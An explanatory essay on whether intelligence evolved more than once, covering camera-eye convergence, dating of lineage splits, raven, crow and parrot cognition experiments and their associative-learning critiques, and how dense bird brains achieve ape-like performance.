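# Birds, octopuses and other evolved minds as evidence about what forms intelligence can take

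## What it means for intelligence to evolve more than once

Crows, parrots and octopuses can solve problems that are new to them, and bees and jumping spiders show parts of the same ability with very small brains. Some of these animals are only remote relatives of humans, and their nervous systems differ from ours and from one another's. Much of their intelligence seems to have evolved after their ancestors split from ours, which would mean that intelligence has evolved more than once.

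Biologists value such cases because humans are only one example of intelligence. They could not tell from the human mind alone whether intelligence requires a large layered brain or a long childhood, or whether these are accidents of primate history. They can investigate this by studying intelligent animals with different bodies and ancestors.

### Intelligence and what shapes it

In comparisons between animals, intelligence means the capacity to solve new problems flexibly by learning, remembering, comparing and planning. *The Cosmic Zoo*, a paper on how likely complex life is to evolve, defines it similarly, as the ability to integrate experience to anticipate the future by some means other than selection. The last condition excludes systems like the immune system, which gets better at fighting infections because the cells that fit them survive and multiply while others die. In practice,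 researchers look for complex adaptive behaviour in the wild, tool use, or success at tasks that animals don't face in nature, such as laboratory puzzles.

In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam argue that people use the word "intelligence" for a mix of separate traits that helped our own ancestors and that occur together almost only in humans. A child who uses tools skilfully can probably also count and control impulses, since these abilities develop together in children, but a sea otter that uses tools may do neither. This is a good reason not to rank species on a single scale. The definition is still usable if one asks which of the component abilities an animal has, and for what sort of problem.

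A cognitive architecture is the way a mind's parts for sensing, memory, learning and control are arranged and connected. Two animals with quite different architectures may both be able to open the same jar. A selection pressure is a feature of animals' lives, such as hidden food or clever rivals, that causes those with some inherited traits to have more offspring than those with others. A constraint is a limit on a mind's design, such as weight, energy, wiring length, lifespan, available data or inherited anatomy. The same pressure may favour better memory in a bird and in an elephant, but the bird has to fit the extra nerve cells into a head small and light enough for flight.

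### Convergence, homology and the camera eye

Convergent evolution occurs when lineages separately evolve similar traits that their common ancestor lacked. Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. The textbook case of convergence is the camera eye, a closed chamber in which a lens focuses an image onto a light-sensitive sheet, the retina. Humans and other vertebrates (animals with backbones) have camera eyes, and so do octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, which belong to the cephalopods, a branch of the molluscs.

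The common ancestor of molluscs and vertebrates had no image-forming eye. *Developmental Principles* points out that the other living molluscs and the closest living relatives of the vertebrates have simpler eyes. Even *Nautilus*, a shelled cephalopod, has an open pinhole eye with no lens or cornea, according to *Transcriptome Analysis of Nautilus and Pygmy Squid Developing Eye*.

The two kinds of camera eye also differ in ways we would expect if they evolved separately. In a cephalopod, light falls directly on the light-sensing cells, but a vertebrate's retina is back to front, so light has to cross several layers of other cells first. The light-sensing cells are also of different types, with stacks of membrane disks in vertebrates and tiny finger-like projections in cephalopods.

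Squid also do much of their early visual processing in the brain, whereas vertebrates have nerve cells in the retina that process the image before it leaves the eye. In *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025) recorded which genes were active in 98,537 single cells of a small squid. They found only four cell types in its retina but 26 major cell populations in the adult optic lobes, the parts of the brain to which the eyes connect. A century ago, the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal noticed the optic lobe's likeness to the vertebrate retina and called its outer layer the "deep retina".

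Genetics complicates this picture, because a gene called *Pax6* helps direct eye development in both groups and in insects. *Primer and interviews* recounts that when mouse *Pax6* is switched on in the wrong tissue of a fly larva, the fly grows extra eye units. These are units of a fly's compound eye, not a mouse's eye, so the mouse gene triggers their growth and the fly's own machinery builds the units.

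Biologists use the term deep homology when two lineages separately build structures using old genes or cell types that both inherited. *Pax6* is older than the last common ancestor of vertebrates and cephalopods, but each lineage recruited it independently for its camera eye (McCune and Schimenti 2012, *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits*), so the eyes are not homologous even though the gene is. A shared gene is weak evidence that two lineages inherited the organ itself from a common ancestor. The old gene *Distal-less*, for example, helps make butterfly eyespots, starfish tube feet and the limbs of land vertebrates, and nobody thinks those are versions of one structure.

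McCune and Schimenti also insist that any statement about homology should name its level. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs, which both groups inherited from early four-legged animals, but not as wings. The level also matters when comparing the forebrains of birds and mammals, because a region, a circuit and a cell type can each have a different history.

### The family tree

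Researchers usually date a split between two lineages by comparing the DNA of their living descendants and using dated fossils to convert the differences into years. The accuracy of this method, called the molecular clock, is limited by the fossils used to calibrate it.

The lineages leading to birds and mammals split about 320 million years ago, by the conventional estimate. In *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution*, Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues (2025) collected 30 recent clock estimates for the split between the mammal line and the line of reptiles and birds. The median was 319 million years, and the estimates ranged from 308.5 to 334.7 million.

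The same paper gives a reason to think these figures are too low. It describes clawed footprints in an Australian sandstone between about 354 and 359 million years old, most probably made by an early reptile. If reptiles existed by then, their lineage had already split from that of mammals. Uppsala University's *355 million-year-old footprints rewrite the history of backboned land animals* (2025) describes the evidence as a single slab about half a metre wide. The identification relies heavily on the claws, which early reptiles and their relatives had but other early four-legged animals almost never did. The cluster of DNA dates around 320 million years ago is only weak evidence against an earlier split, because older fossil finds helped to calibrate those dates. The difference hardly matters for comparing minds, since crows and chimpanzees have evolved separately for more than 300 million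 years on either dating.

The split between vertebrates and molluscs is far older, and its date is much less certain. Both belong to the bilaterians, animals with matching left and right sides, and their lines separated at or soon after the origin of that group. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) dates that origin to between 582 and 569 million years ago. *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues, 2026) gives central estimates of 667 to 692 million years ago.

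The disagreement is about how to interpret missing fossils. A molecular clock needs an upper limit, a date when the group had not yet appeared. The only evidence for such a date is rock that should contain the group's fossils but does not. Carlisle and colleagues used a Chinese deposit some 587 million years old, which is rich in finely preserved microscopic fossils but has no clear bilaterians. Lole Durbin and colleagues then examined a Mongolian deposit with several of the same species, equally well preserved. It also has no definite animals, yet it formed between about 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. The absence of animal fossils from this kind of rock is therefore weak evidence that animals had not yet appeared. When the team moved the upper limit for all animals by 240 million years, the date for bilaterians moved by 120 million. About all anyone can safely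 say is that the date is well over 500 million years ago, which is consistent with both studies.

Insects are on the mollusc side of this old divide, so an octopus is more closely related to a bee than to a crow, but only slightly. Carlisle and colleagues estimate that the insect and mollusc lineages split almost immediately after the divide, between 571 and 559 million years ago.

The pairs also differ in how much they had in common at the start. The ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal with a vertebrate brain. No one has found a fossil of the ancestor of octopuses and humans, and *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes two rival views of it. On one view, it had a simple brain in three parts. On the other, it had only a diffuse net of nerve cells, which would mean that octopus and human brains evolved separately.

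### Nerve cells and brain size

Neurons are cells that carry signals through a nervous system and pass them on at junctions called synapses. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of particular synapses. Some brain regions mainly process one sense or control muscles. Associative areas combine information from several senses with memory and influence what the animal does next, so they are the first place to look for the mechanisms behind flexible behaviour.

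Weight is the simplest of at least three ways to measure brain size. Apes have much heavier brains than birds, yet crows and parrots match apes on many tests. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, said that the birds perform about as well as chimpanzees, although their brains weigh about 10 grams and a chimpanzee's weighs about 400.

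Measures of relative brain size correct for the tendency of larger animals to have larger brains. The most common one, the encephalisation quotient, divides an animal's brain weight by the weight expected for its body size, and humans have the highest value of any living species. It works tolerably well within a group of related animals but poorly between groups. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* observes that birds generally score lower than most mammals, despite their tools and elaborate nests. About two-thirds of an octopus's neurons lie outside its brain, so a measure based on brain weight leaves out most of its nervous system.

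Neuron count is a separate measure from brain size, because neurons vary in size and in how tightly they pack. For two hypothetical brains, one weighing 10 grams with 200 million neurons per gram has as many neurons as one weighing 40 grams with 50 million per gram. Density alone is no guide to intelligence either. Desmond and Haslam note that shrews have some of the highest neuron densities among mammals without being notably clever. A shrew's brain is so small that even dense packing yields a modest total. Even an accurate count leaves out how the neurons connect.

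### How a case becomes evidence

When two lineages evolve a similar ability independently, the features they share may be necessary for it, while the features on which they differ can vary without preventing it.

The camera eye illustrates this reasoning. The vertebrate and cephalopod versions both have a lens in front of a light-sensitive sheet, because a bare sheet forms no image and a pinhole forms a sharp one only by letting in very little light. Other features evidently could vary, including the direction the retina faces, the type of light-sensing cell, and even the material of the lens. One family of proteins in the squid's lens derives from an enzyme and is found only in cephalopods.

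The same argument can be applied to brains, but there is no equivalent of optics to check it against. *Cephalopod Brains* attributes the resemblances between the nervous systems of distantly related animals to shared computational and functional constraints. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* goes further, treating the features that clever birds and mammals evolved separately as probably "hard-to-replace". That may be right, but resemblances can have other causes. Both lineages may have inherited the feature or its precursors, in which case they count as one case, not two. The feature may also be a consequence of having neurons at all, which would make it evidence about neurons more than about intelligence. With only a handful of lineages to compare, the resemblance could also be a coincidence.

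Comparing close relatives helps show whether a feature is necessary for an ability, sufficient for it, or inherited. If relatives that lack the ability also have the feature, the feature cannot be sufficient for the ability and is more likely to have been inherited from a common ancestor. If the feature appears only alongside the ability, in several lineages, the case that it is necessary gets stronger. These comparisons need a reliable family tree, which is why *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* (O'Brien, Roumbedakis and Winkelmann, 2018) ranks better trees among the most pressing tasks in the field.

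Differences between intelligent animals support firmer conclusions than similarities do. One animal that plans ahead without a layered cortex proves that planning does not need one, whereas ten animals that share a feature only make it probable that the feature matters. Shared features are stronger evidence when the animals are distantly related, because a feature that octopuses share with crows is harder to attribute to inheritance than one that crows share with apes. Maria Tosches, who studies brain evolution, told Quanta Magazine that there are limited ways to make an intelligent brain "at least within vertebrates", and called the world beyond them "a wild west".

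### Two dangers in comparing species

The whole argument assumes that the animals really do have a similar ability, and there are two standard ways to get this wrong.

One mistake is to read rich thought into simple learning or instinct. Desmond and Haslam mention an octopus named Otto that shot jets of water at the bright lights near its tank and short-circuited the aquarium's electrics. The anecdote fits two explanations. Otto may have had a plan, or it may have squirted at something irritating and formed a habit because the irritation stopped, as a great many animals can. Desmond and Haslam's other example is the California ground squirrel, which chews shed rattlesnake skin and rubs it on its fur, masking its scent from snakes. People find this ingenious but are unimpressed when the same squirrel freezes in front of a car, although keeping still is a sound defence against predators that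 react to movement. To separate understanding from habit, an experimenter has to change the problem so that the old response fails, then watch the animal's first attempts, before it can form a new habit.

The other danger is to test animals only on what humans do well. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* attributes part of the problem to hand-eye coordination, which many tasks favour because it mattered greatly in human evolution. In an early test of tool use described in the NZ Herald, experimenters gave elephants a stick and put food just out of reach. The elephants knew where the food was and could pick up the stick, but never used it to get the food. They were using smell to find the food, and researchers later realised that an elephant has trouble smelling while it holds a stick in its trunk. Chimpanzees don't have this problem because they hold sticks in their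 hands.

A failed test is therefore weak evidence until researchers have checked that the task suits the animal's senses and body, as is a passed test until they have ruled out simpler explanations. These precautions can conflict. Extra controls against simple learning usually require more unfamiliar apparatus and more repetition, and the animal may then fail because it is frightened or has lost interest in the food.

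## What crows, ravens and parrots can do

Parrots and corvids stand out among birds in tests of flexible problem solving. Corvids are the crow family, which also includes ravens, jays, magpies, rooks and jackdaws. Among wild corvids, Clark's nutcrackers can remember around 10,000 places where they have stored food, and New Caledonian crows make their own tools (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026, *Development of cognition in corvids*). But a nutcracker's memory for hiding places doesn't prove that it can solve other kinds of problems, so researchers give more weight to tasks that the birds don't meet in nature, especially those already given to monkeys or apes.

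### Ravens and apes on the same tests

The broadest comparison uses tests that an earlier team designed for children, chimpanzees and orangutans. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted the tests for use with a beak. They took eight ravens from captive parents at three weeks old, raised them by hand, and gave them nine physical and six social tasks at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months. One bird stopped cooperating during the second round.

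In one physical task, the experimenter hides food under one of three cups and swaps their positions. In another, the experimenter shakes an empty cup, which makes no sound, and lifts the other cup without shaking it. To choose correctly, a bird has to infer that the shaken cup would have rattled if it held food. The social tasks include choosing the cup that a person points at and choosing the cup whose lid a person is struggling to remove.

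The ravens did about as well as the apes at judging quantities and at reading a person's intentions. They did slightly worse on cause and effect and on communication, and clearly worse at keeping track of where food was. The statistical support for this uneven profile is borderline. When Pika and colleagues tested whether the gap between ravens and apes varied with the type of task, they got a p-value of 0.059, which they call significant although it is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

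Finding no difference between ravens and chimpanzees doesn't prove that they are equal. On the cause-and-effect tasks, the estimates imply that a chimpanzee's odds of a correct answer were about 1.45 times a raven's, with a margin of error from 0.9 to 2.5 times. That range is consistent with a tie, but also with a sizeable advantage for the chimpanzees.

The low spatial scores are surprising in a bird that lives partly by hiding food and stealing what others have hidden. Pika and colleagues suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food. Birds may also have trouble following human hands. In an experiment described by Miller and colleagues, all 14 New Caledonian crows failed to find food after a person moved it to a new hiding place. The experimenters then trained some of the crows to watch food in a moving hand and others to restrain their impulses. Only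 the crows trained to watch hands improved.

When another team gave four parrot species a version of the test battery used on ravens, the birds performed at chance on all the physical and social scales, which is hard to reconcile with their performance in other experiments. Pika and colleagues point out that the two people who tested the ravens had also raised them. The parrots had fourteen testers, none of whom had raised them by hand. A bird's score on this battery evidently depends on its relationship with people as well as on its abilities.

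### Memory and shape in carrion crows

Working memory keeps a few pieces of information available for seconds while an animal uses them. In humans its capacity correlates with reasoning ability, so it makes sense to measure it when looking for general intelligence in another species.

In *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, Balakhonov and Rose (2017) trained two carrion crows for about ten months on a task from a monkey study. A crow saw between two and five coloured squares on a screen. The squares disappeared briefly and came back with one colour changed, and the crow had to peck the changed square. With two squares, the birds were right 94% and 95% of the time. With three, both scored 82%. They scored 74% and 78% with four, and 56% and 57% with five.

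These scores give a rough estimate of how many squares a crow remembered. If it remembers three squares out of four, it will notice the change in about three-quarters of trials, leaving aside lucky guesses. Multiplying the number of squares by the average score gives 1.9, 2.5, 3.0 and 2.8 squares for the four levels of difficulty. The estimate stops rising once there are four squares to remember. Balakhonov and Rose's own calculation for four squares gives 3.1, which is within the range for monkeys and healthy people, so their summary figure of "about four items" is a little high.

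In crows, as in monkeys, accuracy depended mainly on how many squares were on the same side of the screen as the one that changed. It was 96% if that square was alone there, 78% with one other square and 58% with two. Squares on the opposite side mattered little to the crows and hardly at all to the monkeys, as if each half of the visual field had its own limit. Recordings from single neurons are needed to tell whether the same mechanism sets that limit in both animals, because behaviour can't show this.

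Using the same task was important because estimates vary with the procedure, from two to four items for rhesus monkeys and from one to two for pigeons. Even so, the match was imperfect. The monkeys had their heads held still and answered with an eye movement, whereas the crows could look over the second display before pecking.

Differences in procedure are a bigger problem in *Crows recognize geometric regularity* (Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder, 2025). The researchers taught two carrion crows to find the odd one out among six shapes, such as a crescent among stars. They then showed the crows six four-sided figures, one with a corner out of place. The birds had never had to pick one four-sided figure from among others. In their first ten trials, the two crows chose correctly 50% and 60% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Over the first 60 trials, they scored 48% and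 57%.

Both crows found the intruder more easily when the other figures had right angles, parallel sides or symmetry. Humans show the same effect, but baboons in an earlier study did not, which had led some researchers to suggest that a feeling for geometric regularity is unique to humans. The crow study is good evidence against that suggestion, but weak evidence that crows outdo baboons, because Schmidbauer and colleagues moved the corner by 75% of the average distance between corners, compared with 33% for the baboons, and required steadier performance in training before the test began. A crow could also succeed without any notion of parallel lines, since a distortion may be easier to see against a regular pattern. The first trials do establish that the crows had learned a rule, "find the odd one out", that they could apply to new material.

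### The raven planning experiment

Scrub-jays store food at night in the places where they will need it for breakfast. Sceptics say this may be a specialised instinct of birds that hide food. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, therefore tested ravens on tool use and trading with people, which ravens don't habitually do in nature. The study used five hand-raised adults, with four taking part in each version of the experiment.

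In the tool version, a raven first had five trials in which it learned that dropping a particular kind of stone into a box released food. It also had a chance to find out that some other objects didn't work. The next day it saw the box with food inside but had no stone, and then watched someone take the box away. An hour later, in a different place, an experimenter let it take one item from a tray holding the stone and three useless objects. The box came back fifteen minutes later. The raven could get the food only if it had chosen the stone, kept it and brought it to the box.

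The trading version was similar. The ravens had 35 training trials in which they swapped a bottle-cap token for food. Later, a person who had never traded with them offered the tray three times in a row, and the trader appeared in a different place 15 minutes afterward.

Counting both versions, the ravens chose correctly on all eight of their first trials. Guessing among four objects would produce this result about once in 65,000 attempts. In six of the eight cases, the bird later used the object. These were the first times any of the ravens had saved the items by hiding them.

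Kabadayi and Osvath then varied the task. In one test the wait was 17 hours. In two others the tray also held a small piece of food, and the bird could either eat it at once or take the stone or token, which would bring a better reward. The table lists the tests in the order the birds took them.

| Wait before the object was useful | Small food on the tray | Stone chosen | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
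| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| Almost none | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

Results varied between birds. With food on the tray and a 15-minute wait, one male took the token in 12 of 14 trials, but one female took it in only 7. The same female is missing from the later stone trials because on her ninth trial she invented a way to open the box without the stone.

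Kabadayi and Osvath argue that passing up the small piece of food shows self-control, and that the rise from about 74% to 100% when there was no wait shows that the ravens took time into account. They reason that an object with a fixed value should be equally attractive whatever the delay.

### Could simple learning produce the same choices?

Associative learning gradually links stimuli, actions and rewards through experience. Most animals can do it, and it doesn't require imagining the future. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) used a computer model similar to reinforcement learning in AI to test whether associative learning could produce the ravens' results.

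In the model every situation has an inborn value, *u*. Good food has a *u* of 6, the small piece of food has 2, and a stone has none. The simulated bird also learns two further values. One, *v*, is the value of a particular action in a situation, and the other, *w*, is the value of the situation itself. After each action, both move a fifth of the way towards the total value of whatever comes next:

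change in *v* = 0.2 × (*u* of next situation + *w* of next situation − *v*)

change in *w* = 0.2 × (*u* of next situation + *w* of next situation − *w*)

Suppose neither the stone nor the box has any learned value at first. The first time the bird uses the stone to get food, the box gains 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The second time, picking up the stone leads to a box now worth 1.2, so the stone gains 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. After the third time the stone is worth 0.62, and with enough repetition its value approaches that of the food. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. A click becomes rewarding in the same way to an animal that has often heard one just before being fed.

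The simulated bird usually picks the action with the highest *v*, but sometimes tries others. Given two options worth 4 and 2, it takes the better one about 88% of the time. Its choice of the stone over the small piece of food looks like self-control but requires no restraint, because the stone has become worth more to the bird.

Lind ran 500 simulated birds through the ravens' training and tests. Like the ravens, they did well in the first test, worse when food appeared on the tray, and almost perfectly when there was no wait. Their results closely matched the ravens' with tokens, but they succeeded less often than the ravens with the stone. A simpler version of the model, without the *w* values, failed completely and learned to take the small food reward.

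The simulation also accounts for the effect of delay. Without the wait, every correct choice led straight to a reward, which strengthened the habit faster. The ravens also took this test last, after many rewarded trials. In a short commentary, *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, Hampton (2019) concluded that the raven study does not demonstrate planning.

The most obvious answer from Kabadayi and Osvath's supporters is that the ravens chose correctly on their first trials, before any delayed reward could have taught them to. But the training had already made the stone and token valuable, which weakens this answer. A better one is that Lind's model leaves out part of what the ravens did. It assumes that the birds already know how to hold objects and move between rooms, and it treats the delay as time in which nothing happens, when the ravens had to keep the object,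 sometimes overnight, and bring it to the right place. A critic could respond that ravens often hide things they value anyway, but someone would have to build that into a model and test it.

The two sides also use the word "planning" differently. Lind reports that *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018) defines flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal can't sense, in areas where it has no natural predisposition. Lind's simulated birds meet that definition, although they can't imagine anything. If planning requires an animal to represent a future event, the raven experiment is inconclusive, because both explanations predict the same choices.

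A better experiment would make several objects equally valuable and change which one the bird will need. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), a team that included both believers and sceptics, did almost exactly this in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. They taught crows to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. They also used the stick and tube alone to teach a routine in which the crows saw the apparatus, chose an object five minutes later in another compartment, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that.

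In the test, the crows saw either the platform or the dispenser at the start of the routine. They then chose from the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball and a piece of apple. Three of the four crows tended to choose the tool that fitted what they had seen, getting 9, 7 and 7 right out of 10, where guessing would give 2. The fourth got 3. Crows choosing by past reward should have taken the stick, which had earned them the most food during the routine.

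This is hard to explain by the value of the objects alone. The crows must have retained information about a particular problem during the five-minute gap and used it to choose. They might still have done so without imagining the future, if remembering the platform reminded them of the stone that went with it. Boeckle and colleagues accept that they can't completely rule out associative learning. They propose a control in which the crow sees someone remove or destroy the apparatus before it chooses. A crow that was thinking ahead should then take the apple, while one relying on a learned pairing should still take the stone.

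### Parrots and the value of tokens

*Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) describes a study that provides a useful check on the token experiments. African grey parrots and three species of macaw chose between a piece of food and a token they could exchange for food. When the token would get them better food, birds of all four species gave up the immediate food, although two of the macaw species did so less often when the gain was small.

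The experimenters also included trials in which the birds gained nothing by trading. All but one of the birds took the food when it was worth more than the token, so most weren't choosing tokens blindly. When the two were worth the same, however, about half of the grey parrots and some of the blue-headed macaws still took the token. The token may have become attractive in itself, as Lind's model would predict, or the birds may have enjoyed the exchange. Evidently the same bird can compare outcomes and also be swayed by an object's learned value, so the two explanations of the raven results could both be right.

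A grey parrot called Griffin could wait up to 15 minutes for a larger reward. It had learned that tokens stood for pieces of cashew. A person put a cup with fewer tokens within its reach and one with more tokens out of reach, and told it to wait. If Griffin touched the near cup, it got the smaller number of pieces. The delay varied unpredictably from 10 seconds to 15 minutes, and Griffin waited in most trials, including some of the longest. It hadn't just learned to sit still, because it rarely waited when the cup with more tokens was already available.

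In another test, where pieces of food piled up in front of the bird until it began to eat, grey parrots waited only two or three seconds. The gap between three seconds and 15 minutes is far larger than most differences researchers report between species. Individual talent may explain part of the gap, since Griffin is one bird with long experience of experiments. The tokens may also have helped by putting some distance between the parrot and the food.

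### General ability or a collection of skills?

People who credit these birds with general intelligence may mean that they can use their abilities outside the settings in which those abilities evolved. There is good evidence that they can. Ravens don't trade in the wild, and no one has seen wild New Caledonian crows use stones as tools, but they have done so in experiments. Rooks don't use tools in the wild either, but they can use and modify them in the laboratory. Rigid instincts alone would not produce such behaviour.

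They may instead mean that one shared capacity underlies success in many different tasks. If so, an individual that does well on one test should tend to do well on others, as people do. Testing this requires giving the same varied tests to many individuals, but the corvid experiments had two, four or eight birds. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* argues that cognitive skills need not go together at all. The ravens' scores are compatible with that view. The birds did best on quantity tasks and worst on spatial tasks, and individuals differed in which types of task they did well on.

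Working memory is the most plausible shared capacity, because planning and comparison both depend on it. Balakhonov and Rose suggest that if crows and monkeys separately evolved a large working memory, higher cognition in general probably requires one. Their result fits this idea but doesn't test it, since nobody has shown that crows with more working memory also plan better.

Specialised tendencies matter too. Hand-raised young New Caledonian crows start using tools even if nobody shows them how. Miller and colleagues compare them with young ravens, which handle objects just as much. The crows combine objects more and more, for example by poking one into another, while the ravens start to do this less about six weeks after they leave the nest. The crows seem to inherit a strong interest in probing with objects and learn from experience how to use it. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with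 Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) tested seven birds on tasks that needed up to three tools in sequence. They warn that several different mental processes could produce such a performance.

### Small samples and hand-reared birds

The two crows in Balakhonov and Rose's study completed hundreds of trials a day, so luck can't explain their scores. Their results prove that a crow can do the task, but two birds provide very little evidence about the average crow, and we would need to know the average to claim that crows equal monkeys.

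The birds that reach the final test aren't a random sample. One of Kabadayi and Osvath's ravens was too afraid of the box to take part in the tool version. Boeckle and colleagues started with nine New Caledonian crows, but three never mastered the tools and two more failed to learn the routine. Their result of three out of four birds therefore leaves out five of the crows they started with. Excluding birds that don't complete the training is reasonable when asking whether any crow can plan, but the results are then little evidence of how common the ability is.

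Hand-rearing makes birds calmer around people and test equipment and gives them a lifetime of practice with human objects, which probably raises their scores compared with those of wild birds. But human testers can lower scores. Ravens begin following the gaze of other ravens at about eight weeks old and the gaze of humans about seven weeks later, so a test that relies on human cues may underestimate them. No one knows the size of these effects well enough to correct for them.

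Differences in training affect the comparison with apes as well. Kabadayi and Osvath report that their ravens did at least as well as apes with tools and better than apes at trading. Lind's simulation also reproduced a raven advantage over orangutans and bonobos in a similar tool experiment, without assuming any difference in intelligence. The simulated ravens did better because, like the real ones, they had more training and more chances to learn which objects were useless. In one study, chimpanzees failed to save tokens for a later exchange despite extensive training, but *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013) repeated the task with chimpanzees and orangutans and got different results. The experiments support the claim that some corvids overlap with apes on these tasks, but they aren't enough to rank the two groups.

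### Pressures that corvids and apes share

The psychologists Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argued in 2004 that corvids and apes separately evolved similar mental abilities: causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and foresight. They attributed this to similar evolutionary pressures on the two groups.

When food varies with time and place, as fruit and carcasses do, an animal gains from remembering where it was, when it will be ready and what has already gone. Food is also often hidden in shells, wood or soil, which favours animals that can keep track of things they can't see and work out a sequence of steps to reach them. Ravens live in groups that split up and re-form, and they keep long-term partners, so it helps them to recognise individuals and remember how they behave. According to the social brain hypothesis, such social demands are the main reason for large brains. Corvids and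 apes also develop slowly, which gives their young time to learn from their parents and from their own mistakes.

Each of these could plausibly favour intelligence, but they are difficult to separate because the same species tend to face several of them. *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) found that most of the corvids and parrots tested for self-control live in groups, which makes it impossible to tell how much group life contributes. Food hiding can't be necessary for everything these birds do, because parrots and apes that don't store food can still work out where an object has gone when they didn't see it move.

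Evidence on how corvids' abilities develop is thin. A 2026 review by Miller and colleagues found 47 relevant papers from the previous 20 years, with a median of 12 animals each. The papers covered only 16 of the 139 corvid species, and 45% were about the common raven. Few tested whether a species' social life or diet affects how its abilities develop. The best way to isolate the effect of one evolutionary pressure would be to compare close relatives that differ in only one respect, but nobody has the data to do this for most of the family.

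The review clarifies the role of a long childhood. Young ravens can find a completely hidden object at about 54 days, roughly when they start hiding food properly, and by about 110 days they can keep track of one that is moved while hidden. Human children usually start searching for fully hidden objects at 8 to 12 months. Pika and colleagues' ravens performed as well at four months as at sixteen. However, the same birds repeated the tests and a different person ran the last two rounds, so practice or the change of tester could have hidden an effect of age. If the result holds, most of the abilities tested don't take years to develop.

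Other skills improve with experience. Young New Caledonian crows start picking up their parents' discarded tools at about two months old and take months to become proficient. When another bird watches an adult scrub-jay hide food, the jay later moves the food to a new place, but only if it has stolen food before. The jays apparently use their own experience of stealing to protect their stores. A long development seems to matter more for skills like these, which depend on practice and on dealing with rivals, than for the basic ability to keep track of objects.

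## How bird brains reach similar results with different tissue

A crow's brain weighs about 10 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400, yet their performance overlaps on many tests of problem solving. In mammals, flexible thinking depends heavily on the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons on the outside of the brain. Birds have clumps of neurons instead, which early twentieth-century anatomists took as a sign that birds act mostly on reflex.

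### Many neurons in little space

Flying takes more energy the heavier a bird is, so a light brain benefits birds that fly. But flight can't be the whole reason that bird brains are small, because flightless birds have small brains too. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024), in *Why birds are smart*, point out that ostriches outweigh people but have brains of about 40 grams. The dromornithids, extinct birds that weighed up to 600 kilograms, had brains of only 123 grams. These birds may have inherited a pattern of brain growth from ancestors that flew, or some other constraint may also have limited their brain size.

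Birds make up part of the difference with small, tightly packed neurons. In 2016 Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of parrots and songbirds, which include the crow family. They used isotropic fractionation, a method that turns brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, so that the total can be estimated from a small sample. According to the summary in *Bird brains*, these birds had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size.

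Songbirds and parrots also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, than mammals do. In mammals, most of the pallium forms the neocortex. A typical mammal has about one neuron in the pallium for every four in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* puts the ratio at about one to one in songbirds and 1.6 to one in parrots, based on the 2016 counts.

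A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, a kea (a large New Zealand parrot) has 1.28 billion, and a chimpanzee has 7.4 billion. The difference in pallial neurons is far smaller than the difference in brain weight, so dense packing explains much of how birds get similar results from smaller brains. But the chimpanzee still has about six times as many pallial neurons as either bird.

Güntürkün and colleagues try to close the rest of the gap by looking at associative neurons, which lie between the sensory and motor areas. Crows have about as many of these as a chimpanzee has neurons in its prefrontal cortex, the part of the neocortex most closely tied to planning and self-control. They admit that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because chimpanzees have associative neurons elsewhere too. Chimpanzees probably still have far more in total. Either the tests given to both crows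 and apes don't reveal what the apes' extra neurons do, or something besides the number of neurons matters a great deal.

Comparisons among birds are better evidence that neuron numbers matter. Crows have about twice as many associative neurons as ostriches, whose brains are much larger. In a study of 111 bird species, the number of pallial neurons was the best predictor of how innovative a species was. Such correlations can't prove that extra neurons cause innovation, but they fit the laboratory results. Pigeons, which have fewer associative neurons than crows, can learn many of the same tasks, but they need more trials and examples and have more trouble applying a rule to new material.

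### Neurons that run on less fuel

Neurons use a lot of energy, and among mammals each neuron's energy use seems to be roughly fixed, so a brain with twice as many neurons needs about twice as much energy. This may limit how large a mammal's brain can become. Von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022), in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, found that this constraint is weaker in birds. By their figures, a bird with twice as many neurons as a mammal would use only about two-thirds as much glucose on them.

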